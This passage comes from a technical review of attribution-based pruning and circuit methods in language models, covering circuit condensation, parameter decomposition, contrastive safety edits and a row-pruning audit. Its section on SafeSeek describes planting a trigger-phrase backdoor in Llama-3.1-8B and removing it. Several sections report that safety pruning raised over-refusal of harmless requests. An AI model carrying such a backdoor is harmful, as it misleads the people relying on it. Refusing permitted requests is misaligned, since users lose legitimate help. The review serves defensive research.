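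Two controls test whether the attribution ranking matters when training can repair each cut. When edges were removed in random order, the final circuits were typically 50 times as large. When the highest-scoring edges were removed first, the procedure could not shrink the circuit at all, because training failed to repair the damage from even a 5% cut. The low-scoring edges are therefore easier to do without than the high-scoring ones, at least with about 500 training steps in each round.

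He also removed the circuits themselves. Removing a model's IOI circuit lowered median accuracy from 99% to 52%, where guessing gives 50%. Removing the same number of random edges left it at 98%. Matching the number of edges doesn't rule out an effect of depth, but he also tested replacements within the same layer. When he replaced each selected head that feeds the final output with a different head from its layer, 30 of the 32 circuits did no better than chance.

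A computer can test every subset of edges in a small circuit, which is impossible for a large one. A circuit of 13 edges, for example, has 8,192 subsets. Senthil Kumar ran this test on 19 circuits and found that 11 had no smaller subset that still worked. When he removed edges in pairs, every circuit he tested had at least one pair whose joint effect differed from the sum of the separate effects.

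The circuit belongs to a modified model, but there is fairly good evidence that it still describes the original. The two models give the same answer on a median of 96.5% of test examples, and nearly all the condensed edges already ranked highly in the original model. On IOI in GPT-2, the condensed circuit has a KL divergence of 0.056 from the original model, compared with 0.50 for an equally accurate circuit from the unchanged model, so circuits with the same accuracy can differ widely in how closely they match the original's output distribution.

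Other results suggest that the training simplifies the mechanism. The condensed IOI circuit has 24 heads, 17 of them among the 26 with known roles. It leaves out three of the eight backup name movers, which mainly take over when the usual name movers fail. Senthil Kumar then altered the signal that the S-inhibition heads are supposed to carry. The answer changed as the published account predicts in 93% of cases for the condensed circuit, but in only 64.5% for the unmodified model. The condensed circuit probably fits the account better because it lacks some of the original model's alternative routes. Those routes matter for a safety edit because a behaviour could survive through them.

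### Adversarial parameter decomposition

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, question whether heads and neurons are the right units. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), splits each weight matrix into a sum of matrices called subcomponents, each of which responds to one direction in its input and writes to one direction in its output. A weight matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, and one subcomponent may span several attention heads.

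A second network estimates, for every token, how important each subcomponent is on a scale from 0 to 1. Training pushes these values down so that as few subcomponents as possible count as important. It also requires the model's output to stay the same when the unimportant ones are removed, fully or partly, in any combination.

This requirement is much stricter than the usual test, which removes everything outside the circuit at once. In the earlier example, the unit's second and third inputs cancelled, so a circuit that left out both would pass the usual test. Under the stricter requirement, both inputs count as important because removing only one changes the output a great deal.

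There are far too many combinations to test them all, so the method samples some at random. It finds others with an adversarial search, which uses gradients to look for the removals that damage the output most, and trains the decomposition to withstand them.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 subcomponents were in use, and an average of 205, or 2.1%, mattered at any one token. Randomly removing subcomponents raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.84, a level the original model had already reached after 27% of its training. As a proof of concept, the researchers also rewrote part of the model by hand to change how it predicts emotions.

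Measured faithfulness depends heavily on the strength of the adversarial search. The table gives the KL divergence from the original model as the search for damaging removals gets longer. The decomposition is the same throughout, and the search can weaken only subcomponents rated as less than fully important.

| Search steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
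| 320 | 40.22 |

After 20 steps, the model still produces partly sensible text, but after 160 its predictions have almost nothing in common with the original's. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't desirable, but there is no agreed point to stop the search. A circuit tested against a single fixed ablation has passed a far easier test than any in this table, and its faithfulness score doesn't predict how it would do on a harder one.

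## Building a safety edit from scores

A circuit has to do only one task, but a safety edit has to change one behaviour and leave everything else as it was. This is difficult mainly because a model often uses the same components for an unwanted behaviour as for language in general. Contrastive scores are meant to address this overlap.

It is uncertain how much safety behaviour and general ability rely on the same parts of a model. Li and colleagues cite earlier work that found the parts behind refusal to be few and separate from those behind general ability, but they describe the two as entangled in their own experiments on restoring deleted weights. As they included weights from further down the safety ranking, the average score on ordinary tasks first rose and then fell, but it stayed between 64.80 and 64.88, which is too narrow a range to settle the question.

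### Separating a behaviour from general ability

Let B be a component's average score on samples that show the behaviour, and G its average score on ordinary text. One remedy is to subtract:

D = B − G

The researcher then removes the components with the highest contrastive score, D. A variant divides the scores instead, as B / (G + ε), where a small ε prevents division by zero.

Another remedy uses two lists, the top q% of components by B and the top p% by G. The edit removes the components that are on the first list but not on the second:

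E = top_q(B) \ top_p(G)

where the backslash means "without the members of".

These rules can disagree completely, as three invented components show.

| Component | B | G | B − G | B / G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 10 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Second | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 15 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 20 |

Subtraction ranks the first component highest, although it matters almost as much for ordinary text as for the behaviour. Division ranks the third highest, although it hardly matters for anything. The set rule selects the second component, the one we would want to remove, if the behaviour list contains the top two and the general list contains only the top one. If both lists contain the top two, it selects nothing.

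Subtraction also requires B and G to be on the same scale. If toxic samples double every component's score, perhaps because the model is more confident on them, the ranking by D shifts towards components that are important everywhere. This scaling doesn't change the order of components under division or the set rule. Signed scores cause another problem for subtraction. A component with B = 0 and G = −5 has D = 5, so it ranks above all three components in the table, although it plays no part in the behaviour.

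All of these rules score components one at a time, so they can miss components that work together. The third remedy learns a mask by gradient descent, as edge pruning does for circuits, with a value m_u from 0 (removed) to 1 (kept) for each component u. The training minimises

ℓ[M_m(x), M(x)] + ℓ[M_m(x′), y] + λ · Σ(1 − m_u)

Here M is the original model, M_m is the masked model, and ℓ measures how far an output is from its target. The first term keeps the output unchanged on an ordinary input x. The second moves the output towards a preferred response y on an input x′ that normally triggers the behaviour. The third discourages removing many components. Unlike the other remedies, this one requires the researcher to specify what the model should do instead.

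### Subtraction against toxic and repetitive text

Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues tried subtraction on OPT-125M, the small model from their circuit experiments. They subtract the scores for the undesired behaviour from the general scores and remove the components with the lowest values. This is equivalent to subtracting the general scores from the undesired ones and removing the components with the highest values.

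For toxicity, they took a public collection of prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations and kept the 93 whose responses scored at least 0.9 on Perspective API, a Google classifier that rates toxicity from 0 to 1. The ordinary samples were 128 random passages of web text. They removed the 100 neurons in the first MLP projection with the strongest contrastive LRP scores, about 0.3% of the neurons there. Average toxicity fell significantly, though the effect varied between prompts, and perplexity on WikiText-2 stayed the same.

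The per-prompt results are for the same 93 prompts that supplied the scores, and Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues describe no test on other prompts. The edit may therefore have removed neurons that matter for these particular continuations but not for toxicity in general. They could have checked this with little extra work by testing the edit on a second set of prompts from the same collection.

The choice of prompts makes the result harder to interpret. A response that already scores 0.9 or more for toxicity can hardly score higher, so nearly any change to the model's output will lower the average.

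The researchers found that LRP lowered toxicity more reliably than gradients or Wanda. This is some evidence that the choice of neurons matters, because the other two methods would have done as well if any small disturbance were enough. It is weaker evidence than a random control would give, since the three methods may remove neurons from different layers. The researchers report neither random removal nor a layer-matched control.

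They made a similar edit against repetition, in which a model gets stuck on a word or sentence. They measured repetition by the response uniqueness ratio, which is the number of different tokens in a response divided by the total number. They asked ChatGPT for prompts likely to cause repetition and kept 53 for which OPT's ratio was below 0.5. Removing about 7,000 individual weights from the first MLP projections, or 0.03% of the weights there, made the responses less repetitive with little effect on perplexity. Removing 20 whole neurons also worked, but they recommend removing individual weights.

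Repetition is a reasonable continuation for some of these prompts, which end in phrases like "Repeat this forever:" or consist of one word written three times. The edit may therefore have weakened a useful ability to continue a pattern as well as the tendency to get stuck. Perplexity on encyclopaedia articles would hardly reflect that loss.

A high uniqueness ratio doesn't guarantee good text either, because a string of unrelated words would score 1. As with toxicity, the researchers used other selectors and perplexity as controls, and the results cover the prompts used for scoring. For the weight edits, the comparison between Wanda and LRP also combines a difference in scoring method with a difference in ranking, since the researchers ranked Wanda's scores within rows and LRP's across the model.

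Both edits depend on removing the right number of components. Removing very few changed the behaviour little, while removing many damaged the model. This pattern is weak evidence of where the behaviour lies, because any edit would probably show it, including one that removed components at random. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues nevertheless take it as support for the view that a small part of the model produces the behaviour.

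### Division against unsafe responses

Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, apply division to models of a size that people use in practice. The title refers to the lottery ticket hypothesis that a large network contains small subnetworks that can do its work alone. They suggest that even after safety training, models still contain such subnetworks for unsafe behaviour, left over from the original training.

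Their four-step procedure starts with the target model's own unsafe responses, because a prompt that a public dataset labels unsafe may not elicit an unsafe response from this model.

1. Run the model on many prompts and let a classifier, Llama Guard, label each response as safe or unsafe. Group similar responses and take one from each of 32 groups on either side.
2. Compute Wanda scores on the response tokens only, once for the unsafe responses and once for the safe ones.
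3. Divide the unsafe score of each weight by its safe score, and put the results for each weight matrix on a common scale.
4. Remove 10% of the weights from the matrix with the highest total among its top weights. Recompute and repeat until the model has lost 3% of its parameters.

A slower version follows several sequences of cuts at once and selects those that raise the loss on unsafe responses while keeping it low on safe ones. The table gives results for this version before and after pruning. The first column is the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe response, and utility is another language model's rating on a scale of 1 to 10.

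| Model | Unsafe responses (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.8 / 1.17 | 22.7 / 46.0 | 8.07 / 7.13 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 24.2 / 4.33 | 17.7 / 25.3 | 8.78 / 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small (23B) | 15.8 / 3.83 | 16.3 / 24.3 | 8.90 / 8.06 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 8.00 / 0.67 | 40.2 / 43.0 | 7.40 / 6.97 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.67 / 1.00 | 42.5 / 65.0 | 7.35 / 6.48 |
| Llama-3-8B (SimPO) | 20.2 / 3.67 | 43.0 / 24.3 | 8.61 / 7.13 |

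Unsafe responses became much rarer in all six models. Attacks that disguise or rephrase a harmful request also succeeded less often. On Mistral-7B, the success rates of four such attacks fell from 46–54% to 1–22%.

The loss of utility is larger than the researchers suggest when they call it minimal, and over-refusal rose in five of the six models. In Mistral-7B, refusal of harmless requests doubled, rising by 23.3 percentage points, while refusal of harmful requests rose by 37.5 points, from 55.7% to 93.2%. The edit was therefore somewhat selective, but much of the change is a general increase in refusal. The exception is the Llama-3 variant, in which over-refusal fell along with unsafe responses. Its developers' fine-tuning had damaged its safety training, and the cuts may have undone part of that damage.

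The measure can also undercount unsafe responses. A response counts as unsafe only if Llama Guard flags it and it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. The list includes the word "illegal", so a harmful answer containing that word doesn't count. Llama Guard also selected the samples for scoring, so the edit could fit that classifier's biases. Si and colleagues compared Llama Guard's labels with another model's and found 84% agreement.

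There is a more basic puzzle in the score. The size of the weight is a factor in both Wanda scores, so it cancels in the ratio:

(|w| · a_unsafe) / (|w| · a_safe) = a_unsafe / a_safe

where a is the size of the input over the response tokens. As long as ε is negligible, all weights that read the same input have the same score, whatever their size. The method would then cut off whole inputs of a matrix instead of choosing individual weights.

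In the three Mistral models, all the cuts fell in the attention output projection and the second linear layer of the MLP. Si and colleagues conclude that these parts contribute most to unsafe behaviour. But the inputs to these matrices are the outputs of individual heads and MLP neurons, which vary a good deal with the type of text. Other projections take their input from the residual stream, where each dimension mixes many kinds of information. A score based only on inputs may favour these two types of matrix for this reason alone.

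Si and colleagues compared their repeated search with removing the same proportion of parameters, 3%, in one pass spread evenly over the model. This uniform pruning left 11.2% of responses unsafe and reduced utility to 2.70, so the repeated search is much better. They also tested a long safety prompt, which eliminated unsafe responses in Mistral-7B but raised over-refusal to 59.7%, and checked that the test prompts didn't duplicate those used for scoring. However, they didn't run a control that follows the same sequence of cuts, with the same number of inputs from the same matrices, but chooses the inputs at random. Without it, the results don't establish that the division score finds weights responsible for unsafe responses.

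### Set difference to restore safety after compression

Compression can remove safety behaviour by accident, since components that matter only for harmful requests can rank low when scored on ordinary calibration text. Li and colleagues used Wanda to remove half the weights from each of six vision-language models, and every model then followed more harmful instructions. For Qwen2.5-VL, the average rate across two tests rose from 1.88% to 14.47%. Pruning the same model with SparseGPT raised it only to 3.10%, so the damage depends a good deal on the pruning method.

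They repair the pruned model by putting some of the deleted weights back. First they silence one attention head at a time in the original model and measure how much its internal response to harmful requests changes. They keep the few heads with the largest effect. Within those heads they restore the weights in the set

(top_q(S) ∩ top_r(U)) \ top_p(U)

where S is a weight's score on refusals of harmful requests and U its score on ordinary ones. (They call these weights neurons.) The last part excludes the weights that pruning left in place. For a model pruned by half, p is 50. With q = 35 and r = 70, a deleted weight returns if it ranks in the top 35% for safety and between the 50th and 70th percentiles from the top for ordinary use. The condition on r keeps out weights that are nearly useless for ordinary requests.

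Li and colleagues restored very few of the deleted weights, about two in every million in Qwen2.5-VL. That model's rate of harmful responses fell from 14.47% to 11.02%, recovering 27% of the lost safety. In Qwen2-VL, the rate fell from 22.24% to 16.78%, recovering 35%. Performance on ordinary tasks improved slightly in Qwen2-VL and hardly changed in Qwen2.5-VL.

The results for the other models are less certain. The smallest recovery, 15% in a model based on Llama 3, amounts to seven fewer harmful responses to the 968 harmful requests in the two tests. The largest, 104% in a model based on Mistral, used the best of several settings that the researchers compared on the same tests. With q = 50 instead of 35, the recovery would have been 54%. Choosing settings on separate data would have given a fairer estimate.

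As a control, Li and colleagues restored the selected heads completely. In Qwen2.5-VL, this restored 650 times as many weights and left the model slightly less safe, with 9.4% harmful responses on one test instead of 9.0%. They infer that some weights reduce safety. The difference is two responses out of 500, so the inference is weak, but the comparison shows that restoring the small set of weights works about as well as restoring the whole heads.

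Their main experiments lack a control that restores the same number of deleted weights, chosen at random from the same heads. This control matters because any restoration moves the model back towards the original, which was safer. Restoring two random weights per million seems unlikely to make much difference, but if a test showed that it had no effect, the case for the selected weights would be much stronger.

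### A learned mask against a planted backdoor

In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) learn which components to remove. They tested the method on backdoors, behaviours that an attacker trains into a model to appear only when the input contains a trigger. In one case, they trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse any request that began with a particular nonsense phrase, and it then refused 100% of such requests.

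A backdoor suits the mask objective well because the preferred response is obvious. The model should answer a request with the trigger as it would answer the same request without it. Toxicity has no such ready-made target. Yu and colleagues needed only 100 examples to train the masks. Each mask covers one neuron, defined as a single output of an attention or MLP projection.

During training, a neuron is on if its mask value exceeds a threshold such as 0.5 and off otherwise. Edge pruning instead draws mask values at random. A hard switch has zero slope almost everywhere, so gradient descent would get no signal from it. Yu and colleagues therefore use the straight-through estimator, which keeps the hard switch in the forward pass but treats its slope as 1 in the backward pass.

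Removing 0.42% of the neurons cut the backdoor's success from 100% to 0% on requests like those used in training, and to 0.4% on a different set of questions. Accuracy on other tasks fell only slightly, from 72.5% to 72.0% on grade-school mathematics and from 68.8% to 67.2% on MMLU.

Other backdoors were harder to remove. One made the model misclassify news stories written in a poetic style. After the edit, this backdoor still worked on 15.2% of stories from the training source and 30.1% from another source. In Qwen3-8B, the edit reduced the same backdoor's success rate to 10.9% and 6.6%, so the type of trigger alone doesn't explain the difficulty.

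A low backdoor success rate is not enough to show that an edit worked. Without the straight-through estimator, the edited Llama model also had a backdoor success rate of 0%, but only because the model no longer worked. It solved no mathematics problems, and its MMLU score fell to 25.9%, about what guessing gives.

Yu and colleagues' results suggest that the neurons they removed, which they call the backdoor circuit, aren't the ones that produce the backdoor. They trained a second mask to find a small set of neurons that could carry out the backdoor with everything else switched off. This set contained 1.7% of all neurons, and the backdoor succeeded 100% of the time. The overlap between this set and the cleaned model is also 1.7% of all neurons. If the 0.42% of neurons that the edit removed had come from this set, the overlap would have been only about 1.3%. The cleaned model therefore seems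 to keep almost all the neurons that can run the backdoor alone.

This result is compatible with a successful edit, since removing a few other neurons may be enough to stop the set from having its effect in the full model. But the result contradicts the claim that the backdoor circuit is separate from the components behind ordinary abilities, and it is a reason to check whether the backdoor returns after further training.

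Testing on new questions and measuring other abilities are strengths compared with the toxicity edit. However, the main experiments lack a control that removes a random 0.42% of the neurons, matched by layer. Such a control would probably leave other abilities intact, and it would show whether almost any cut that small breaks the backdoor. A behaviour recently added by brief fine-tuning on 1,000 examples may also be easier to remove than one the model learned throughout its original training, so success with backdoors doesn't guarantee success with toxic language.

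### Protecting safety during fine-tuning

Removing a few parameters can also weaken a model's safety behaviour, and so can ordinary fine-tuning, even on harmless data. Yu and colleagues use their masks to limit the damage from fine-tuning. They identify the components behind refusal, then fine-tune the model on examples of helpful answers. With LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, the share of harmful requests the model handled safely fell from 95.0% to 89.3%. With the masks, it fell only to about 94.0%, and accuracy on mathematics stayed close to the original level.

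The paper describes its procedure inconsistently. The abstract describes protecting the refusal circuit by leaving it out of the fine-tuning, but the method and results sections describe training only the circuit and keeping everything else fixed. If the circuit is frozen, the result suggests that refusal depends on those components, whereas if only the circuit is trained, refusal may survive simply because the fine-tuning changes so little of the model.

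The safety results here are compared only with LoRA. Whether the edit fine-tunes the selected components or freezes them, doing the same to a random set of the same size in each layer would test whether the choice of components matters.

### Scoring against a written description

All the edits so far need samples of the behaviour, and the choice of samples affects what the edits remove. In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) use a description in words instead. They trained a copy of Qwen3-14B, which they call the Reader, to describe what a change to the model's weights has taught it. In each round of training, they added a weight change to the Reader, asked it a general question, such as what it had just learned, and trained it to give the right description. The training data covered several thousand facts and as many behaviours.

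To make an edit, they reverse the direction. They choose a description b of the behaviour they want and compute

L(δ) = −log p(b | question, θ + δ)

where θ is the Reader's weights and δ is a possible change to them. The gradient at δ = 0 indicates which small changes would make the Reader more likely to give the description b. The Reader has the same layout as the original model, so the gradient can also guide the choice of rows to prune in the original. With a description of maintaining safety and a pruning rate of 0.5%, refusal of harmful requests rose from 57.9% to 64.1%.

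The Reader is not yet good at its original task of describing weight changes. Given 100 attempts at describing an unfamiliar change, it produced at least one correct description for 16% of behaviours and 2% of facts. The correct description was only about 13% more probable per token with the right weight change than with another of the same kind. The researchers argue that the gradient can be useful even when the Reader can't describe the change, and the rise in refusal is consistent with this.

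The Reader's training included empty and random weight changes, for which the correct answer was that nothing had been learned. These controls discourage the Reader from inventing descriptions, but they don't test the pruning. The 6.2 percentage point rise in refusal is small, so interpreting it requires knowing how much refusal changes when the same number of random rows is removed from each layer, and how many more harmless requests the edited model refuses.

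## Testing a ranking by removing its top and its bottom

A ranking of components is useful for pruning and editing only if removing the lowest-ranked components does little damage and removing the highest-ranked ones does a lot. To run the two-sided test, the researcher removes the lowest-ranked k% of components, measures the damage, restores the model, does the same with the highest-ranked k%, and compares the results.

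The test comes from research on image classifiers. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) describes two orders for replacing an image's pixels with those of a baseline image. The classifier's confidence in its answer should fall quickly when the most relevant pixels are replaced first (MoRF), and stay high for as long as possible when the least relevant are replaced first (LeRF). Eswar and colleagues apply the same test to a language model by zeroing rows of its weight matrices, without retraining.

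A selector can pass the test of removing its bottom rows and fail the test of removing its top rows. Suppose a model has 100 rows, of which 10 are essential and 20 are useless. One selector puts the 20 useless rows last and orders the other 80 at random. Removing its bottom 20 does no harm, but its top 10 will usually contain only one or two of the essential rows. This selector would be good enough for light compression but not for identifying the rows the model depends on.

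To combine the two halves in one number, Eswar and colleagues define the validity gap of a selector S at rate k as

Gap(S, k) = PPL_top(S, k) − PPL_bottom(S, k)

where PPL_top is the perplexity after removing the highest-ranked k% of rows and PPL_bottom the perplexity after removing the lowest-ranked k%. A good selector should have a large positive gap, and a random ranking should have a gap near zero.

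### Seven selectors, five models

The audit compares seven selectors, which are random order, magnitude, the row version of Wanda, LRP, IG, mean activation and consensus. Mean activation scores a row by the average absolute value of its output. Consensus averages a row's positions in the LRP and IG rankings, so it places a row that is 10% of the way up one list and 30% of the way up the other at 20%.

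Eswar and colleagues tested Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, as well as Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They removed between 0 and 90% of the rows in steps of 5 percentage points, then measured perplexity on WikiText-2 and average accuracy on eight standard tasks. The table gives perplexities for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,376,256 rows in the ranking and a perplexity of 10.6 when intact. Rank stability is the Spearman correlation between scores computed from 8 passages and scores computed from 128.

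| Selector | Rank stability | Bottom 5% removed | Bottom 10% removed | Bottom 30% removed | Top 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 5,647 | 40,100 | 762,286 | 645,432 |
| Magnitude | 1 | 91,800 | 2.19 million | 1.05 million | 2.03 million |
| Wanda (rows) | 0.9998 | 77,800 | 20,000 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 4,175 | 8,689 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 71.3 | 219 | 830 | 8.32 million |
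| IG | 0.965 | 13.3 | 18.3 | 97.8 | 1.40 million |
| Consensus | 0.945 | 12.6 | 16.2 | 66.1 | 1.54 million |

The three attribution selectors are far better than the others at finding rows that Llama-3.1-8B can do without. Eswar and colleagues base most of their comparisons on the results at 30% pruning, but at that rate every version of the model is badly damaged. Even with the consensus, average accuracy falls from 67.1% to 39.2%, compared with about 30% for a model that has stopped working. With LRP, it falls to 29.2%, slightly lower than with random removal. A model with a perplexity of 830 is unusable, even though 830 is much lower than the 762,286 of another pruned version.

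The lower removal rates are closer to practical use, and they show differences between the attribution methods. With 10% of the rows removed, accuracy is 58.4% for IG and 58.0% for the consensus, but only 32.5% for LRP, close to the 31.3% for random removal. On one of the eight tasks, predicting the last word of a passage, the intact model scores 76.6%. It scores 58.6% after removal by IG, 8.6% after removal by LRP, and 0% after removal by any selector that doesn't use attribution.

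On Gemma-3-12B the order reverses at these rates. Removing the bottom 10% by Wanda or mean activation leaves perplexity at 19.0 and accuracy at 69.2%, the same as in the intact model. Removing the bottom 10% by the attribution selectors raises perplexity to between 36 and 57 and lowers accuracy to between 58.5% and 65.2%. At 15%, pruning by Wanda raises perplexity to 15,100.

Eswar and colleagues take the tie as a sign that the bottom of these two rankings is correct on Gemma, but it may have a simpler cause. They count 499 projections in Gemma-3-12B's 38 blocks, although seven per block would make 266. The model also accepts images, and if the extra projections belong to its image encoder, their rows do nothing when the input is text. Wanda and mean activation would score those rows at zero, so pruning would remove them first without affecting the model's output on text. It would still be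 unclear why LRP and IG did not also rank them last.

### How the validity gap can mislead

Mean activation has a validity gap of 790,875 on Llama-3.1-8B, about half that of the consensus. But removing the rows it ranks lowest, which should be dispensable, destroys the model. The gap is large only because removing the rows it ranks highest gives an even higher perplexity.

Differences between such high perplexities mean very little. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of about 128,000. Anything higher is worse than uniform guessing, and how much higher depends on how confidently the broken model predicts the wrong tokens. On Qwen3-8B, removing LRP's top 5% gives a perplexity of 1.29 billion, while removing its top 50% gives 171,000, close to the size of that model's vocabulary. This drop can't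 mean that removing ten times as many rows made the model better. Eswar and colleagues advise reading the most extreme values only as "model collapsed", and the same should apply to any value above the vocabulary size.

Random removal also gives a gap far from zero. The gap is −116,854 on Llama-3.1-8B, −5.1 million on Qwen3-8B and −3 billion on Gemma-3-12B. On the smallest Llama model, six random removals of 30% gave perplexities from 231,310 to 707,057, so a gap of several hundred thousand can arise by chance.

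This matters for the audit's claim that Wanda reverses the order of importance on two of the five models. On Qwen3-8B, removing Wanda's top 30% gives about half the perplexity of removing its bottom 30%, but for random removal the same ratio is less than a third. At 5 and 10%, removing Wanda's top rows does more damage than removing its bottom rows on both models, as it should. The apparent reversal at 30% is therefore weak evidence that Wanda's ranking is reversed.

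Taking logarithms before subtracting removes much of the problem, because the logarithm of perplexity is the average loss per token. On Llama-3.1-8B at 30%, the difference in loss is 10.1 for the consensus, 9.6 for IG and 9.2 for LRP, but only 1.9 for mean activation, 1.0 for Wanda, 0.7 for magnitude and −0.2 for random order. LRP had by far the largest raw gap of the three attribution methods, but it has the smallest difference in loss.

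No single number can compare rankings properly at a pruning rate where the model has already collapsed. So Mishra compared rankings only at the point where accuracy halves, and only if the curve had a measured point between 25 and 50% of the intact model's accuracy. His first sweep on the small models had no point in that range, so he repeated it one head at a time. Several selectors in the row audit make Llama-3.1-8B collapse at the first step of 5%, and comparing them properly would take much smaller steps.

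### Stability against validity

Wanda's rank stability of 0.9998 means that eight short passages give practically the same ranking as 128. The typical size of a projection's inputs changes little between texts, so the ranking depends mostly on the weights and repeats almost as reliably as a magnitude ranking. It is still a very poor guide to which rows can be removed without harming the model.

Eswar and colleagues conclude that stability is neither necessary nor sufficient for causal validity. Wanda and mean activation are good evidence that it isn't sufficient, and Qwen3-8B gives the same result. The evidence that it isn't necessary is much weaker, because none of their selectors is both unstable and valid. Even LRP, the least stable selector they tested, has a high correlation of 0.913.

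Other work suggests that an unstable ranking is a warning sign. Mishra's rankings of single neurons were mostly noise and can't guide a decision. Sheth and colleagues report that their head rankings became less stable and their pruning decisions got worse when they didn't take the median over several subsets of problems. It makes sense to reject a selector whose ranking is unstable, but a stable ranking still has to be tested by removal.

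A ranking can also change a lot without losing its value. Eswar and colleagues rescored Llama-3.1-8B using web text instead of Wikipedia passages. LRP's old and new lists for 30% removal shared about 78% of their rows, and perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from 830 with the old list to 732 with the new one. Perplexity rose from 66 to 85 for the consensus, and more sharply for IG, from 98 to 206. Many rows near the bottom are probably interchangeable.

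*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found a related mismatch between whether a feature survives pruning and how much it affects the output. Features here are directions in a model's activations that a separate network learns to pick out. Some survive pruning almost unchanged and others disappear, but ablating a feature of either kind changed the output by nearly the same amount in all six combinations of model and pruning condition.

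An importance ranking can also become outdated when a large share of components is removed. *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (2026) recomputed importance on pruned models and compared it with the original ranking of the surviving components. The correlation was 0.95 to 0.98 after 10% pruning but 0.69 to 0.77 after 50%. Components in the middle of the ranking moved more than those near the top or bottom. A list for removing 30% extends closer to the middle than a list for 5%, so some of the damage at 30% may come from scoring only once. Removing rows in several rounds, with new scores each time, might reduce it.

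### What makes the consensus work

Removing the 30% of rows that the consensus ranked least important gave the lowest perplexity on four of the five models and a perplexity close to IG's on the fifth. To find out why, Eswar and colleagues ran several controls on two models. The perplexities below are all from removing the bottom 30% of rows in each selector's ranking.

| Rows removed | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
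|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 66.1 | 187 |
| IG | 97.8 | 229 |
| LRP | 830 | 724 |
| Random rows, same number per layer as IG | 1,301 | 3,239 |
| Random rows, same number per layer as LRP | 459 | 649 |
| LRP averaged with shuffled IG ranks | 119 | 276 |
| Rows on both the LRP and IG lists | 10.7 | 20.9 |
| Rows on the LRP list only | 28.0 | 63.1 |
| Rows on the IG list only | 28.3 | 41.7 |
| Random rows | 762,286 | 7.19 million |

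Eswar and colleagues compare the two layer-matched controls with the consensus and conclude that choosing the right layers can't by itself explain the consensus's success. That is correct, but comparing each control with its own selector is more informative. On both models, removing random rows from the same layers as LRP's did less damage than removing LRP's own rows. The difference may be chance, but there is no sign that LRP chooses dispensable rows better than random selection within each layer. Its very large advantage over fully random removal seems to come from how many rows it takes from each layer.

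IG selects rows well within layers, since its rows give a perplexity of 98 on Llama, compared with 1,301 for the layer-matched control. But the control still achieves about 70% of IG's improvement over random removal, measured in average loss, and the share is similar on Qwen.

The control with shuffled ranks tests whether averaging any two lists would help. It randomly reassigns IG's ranks among the rows, then averages them with LRP's ranks. This replaces more than a third of LRP's list with other rows, yet perplexity on Llama falls from 830 to 119. The real consensus lowers it further, to 66, so IG's information matters. But adding noise to a good ranking should make it worse, so the improvement with shuffled ranks is another sign that LRP places some important rows near the bottom.

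Eswar and colleagues found that removing the rows that only LRP ranks as unimportant gave a lower perplexity than removing the rows that both methods rank as unimportant. Removing the rows that only LRP ranks as important gave a higher perplexity than removing those that both methods rank as important. Eswar and colleagues infer that the rows on which the methods disagree carry a stronger causal signal than the rows on which they agree.

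However, the lists have very different lengths. At 30%, LRP and IG share about two thirds of their rows, so the shared list should hold about 20% of the model's rows and each exclusive list about 10%, though Eswar and colleagues don't report these sizes. Removing 10% of the rows by consensus gives a perplexity of only 16.2 on Llama and 28.8 on Qwen, lower than removing either exclusive list, so at equal length the exclusive lists are worse at finding dispensable rows. When the important rows are removed, all the perplexities being compared are far above the vocabulary size.

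Agreement looks much more promising, since removing the shared list barely raises Llama's perplexity. But that result is hard to reconcile with the rest of the audit. The overlap figures imply that the shared list contains the 5% of rows that the consensus ranks lowest. Removing those rows alone raises perplexity to 12.6, yet removing them together with many others supposedly gives only 10.7. LRP's full list is the shared list plus its exclusive list. Removing the shared list gives 10.7, removing the exclusive list gives 28.0, and removing both gives 830. Either each part can compensate for the loss of the other to a remarkable degree, or the shared list was much shorter than the overlap implies. Publishing the number of rows on each list would settle which is true.

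The consensus can also fail where both of its sources do well. On the 3-billion-parameter Llama, removing the bottom 10% gives a perplexity of 257 with the consensus, 34 with LRP and 26 with IG. At 25%, perplexity with the consensus falls to 75. Removing a few critical rows could cause a jump like this, and later removals could partly cancel the effect. Anyone who tested only at 30%, where the consensus is the best of the seven selectors, would miss this failure.

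### Why Wanda fails on rows

The row audit scores whole rows instead of single weights and ranks them across the whole model, whereas Wanda usually ranks weights within each row. The audit's results therefore don't necessarily contradict Wanda's good record of removing half of a model's weights with moderate damage.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced the Wanda pruning method in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*. They found that ranking weights within each row consistently worked better for language models than ranking them across a whole layer, even when they scored weights by magnitude alone. They found no such advantage in image classifiers, and attribute the difference to language models needing balanced pruning across their outputs.

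Zeroing whole rows is the most unbalanced way to prune, because some outputs lose all their weights and others lose none. Ranking rows globally also lets some layers lose more rows than others. In Llama-3.1-8B, the row version of Wanda gives its highest scores to late layers, while LRP and IG give theirs to early and middle layers. The rank correlation between Wanda and IG is −0.58. Wanda therefore tends to remove rows from early layers, whose outputs may be small but feed into all later layers.

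After pruning each layer, the original procedure also recomputes the inputs to the next, so its scores reflect earlier cuts. Eswar and colleagues instead score all rows once, on the intact model.

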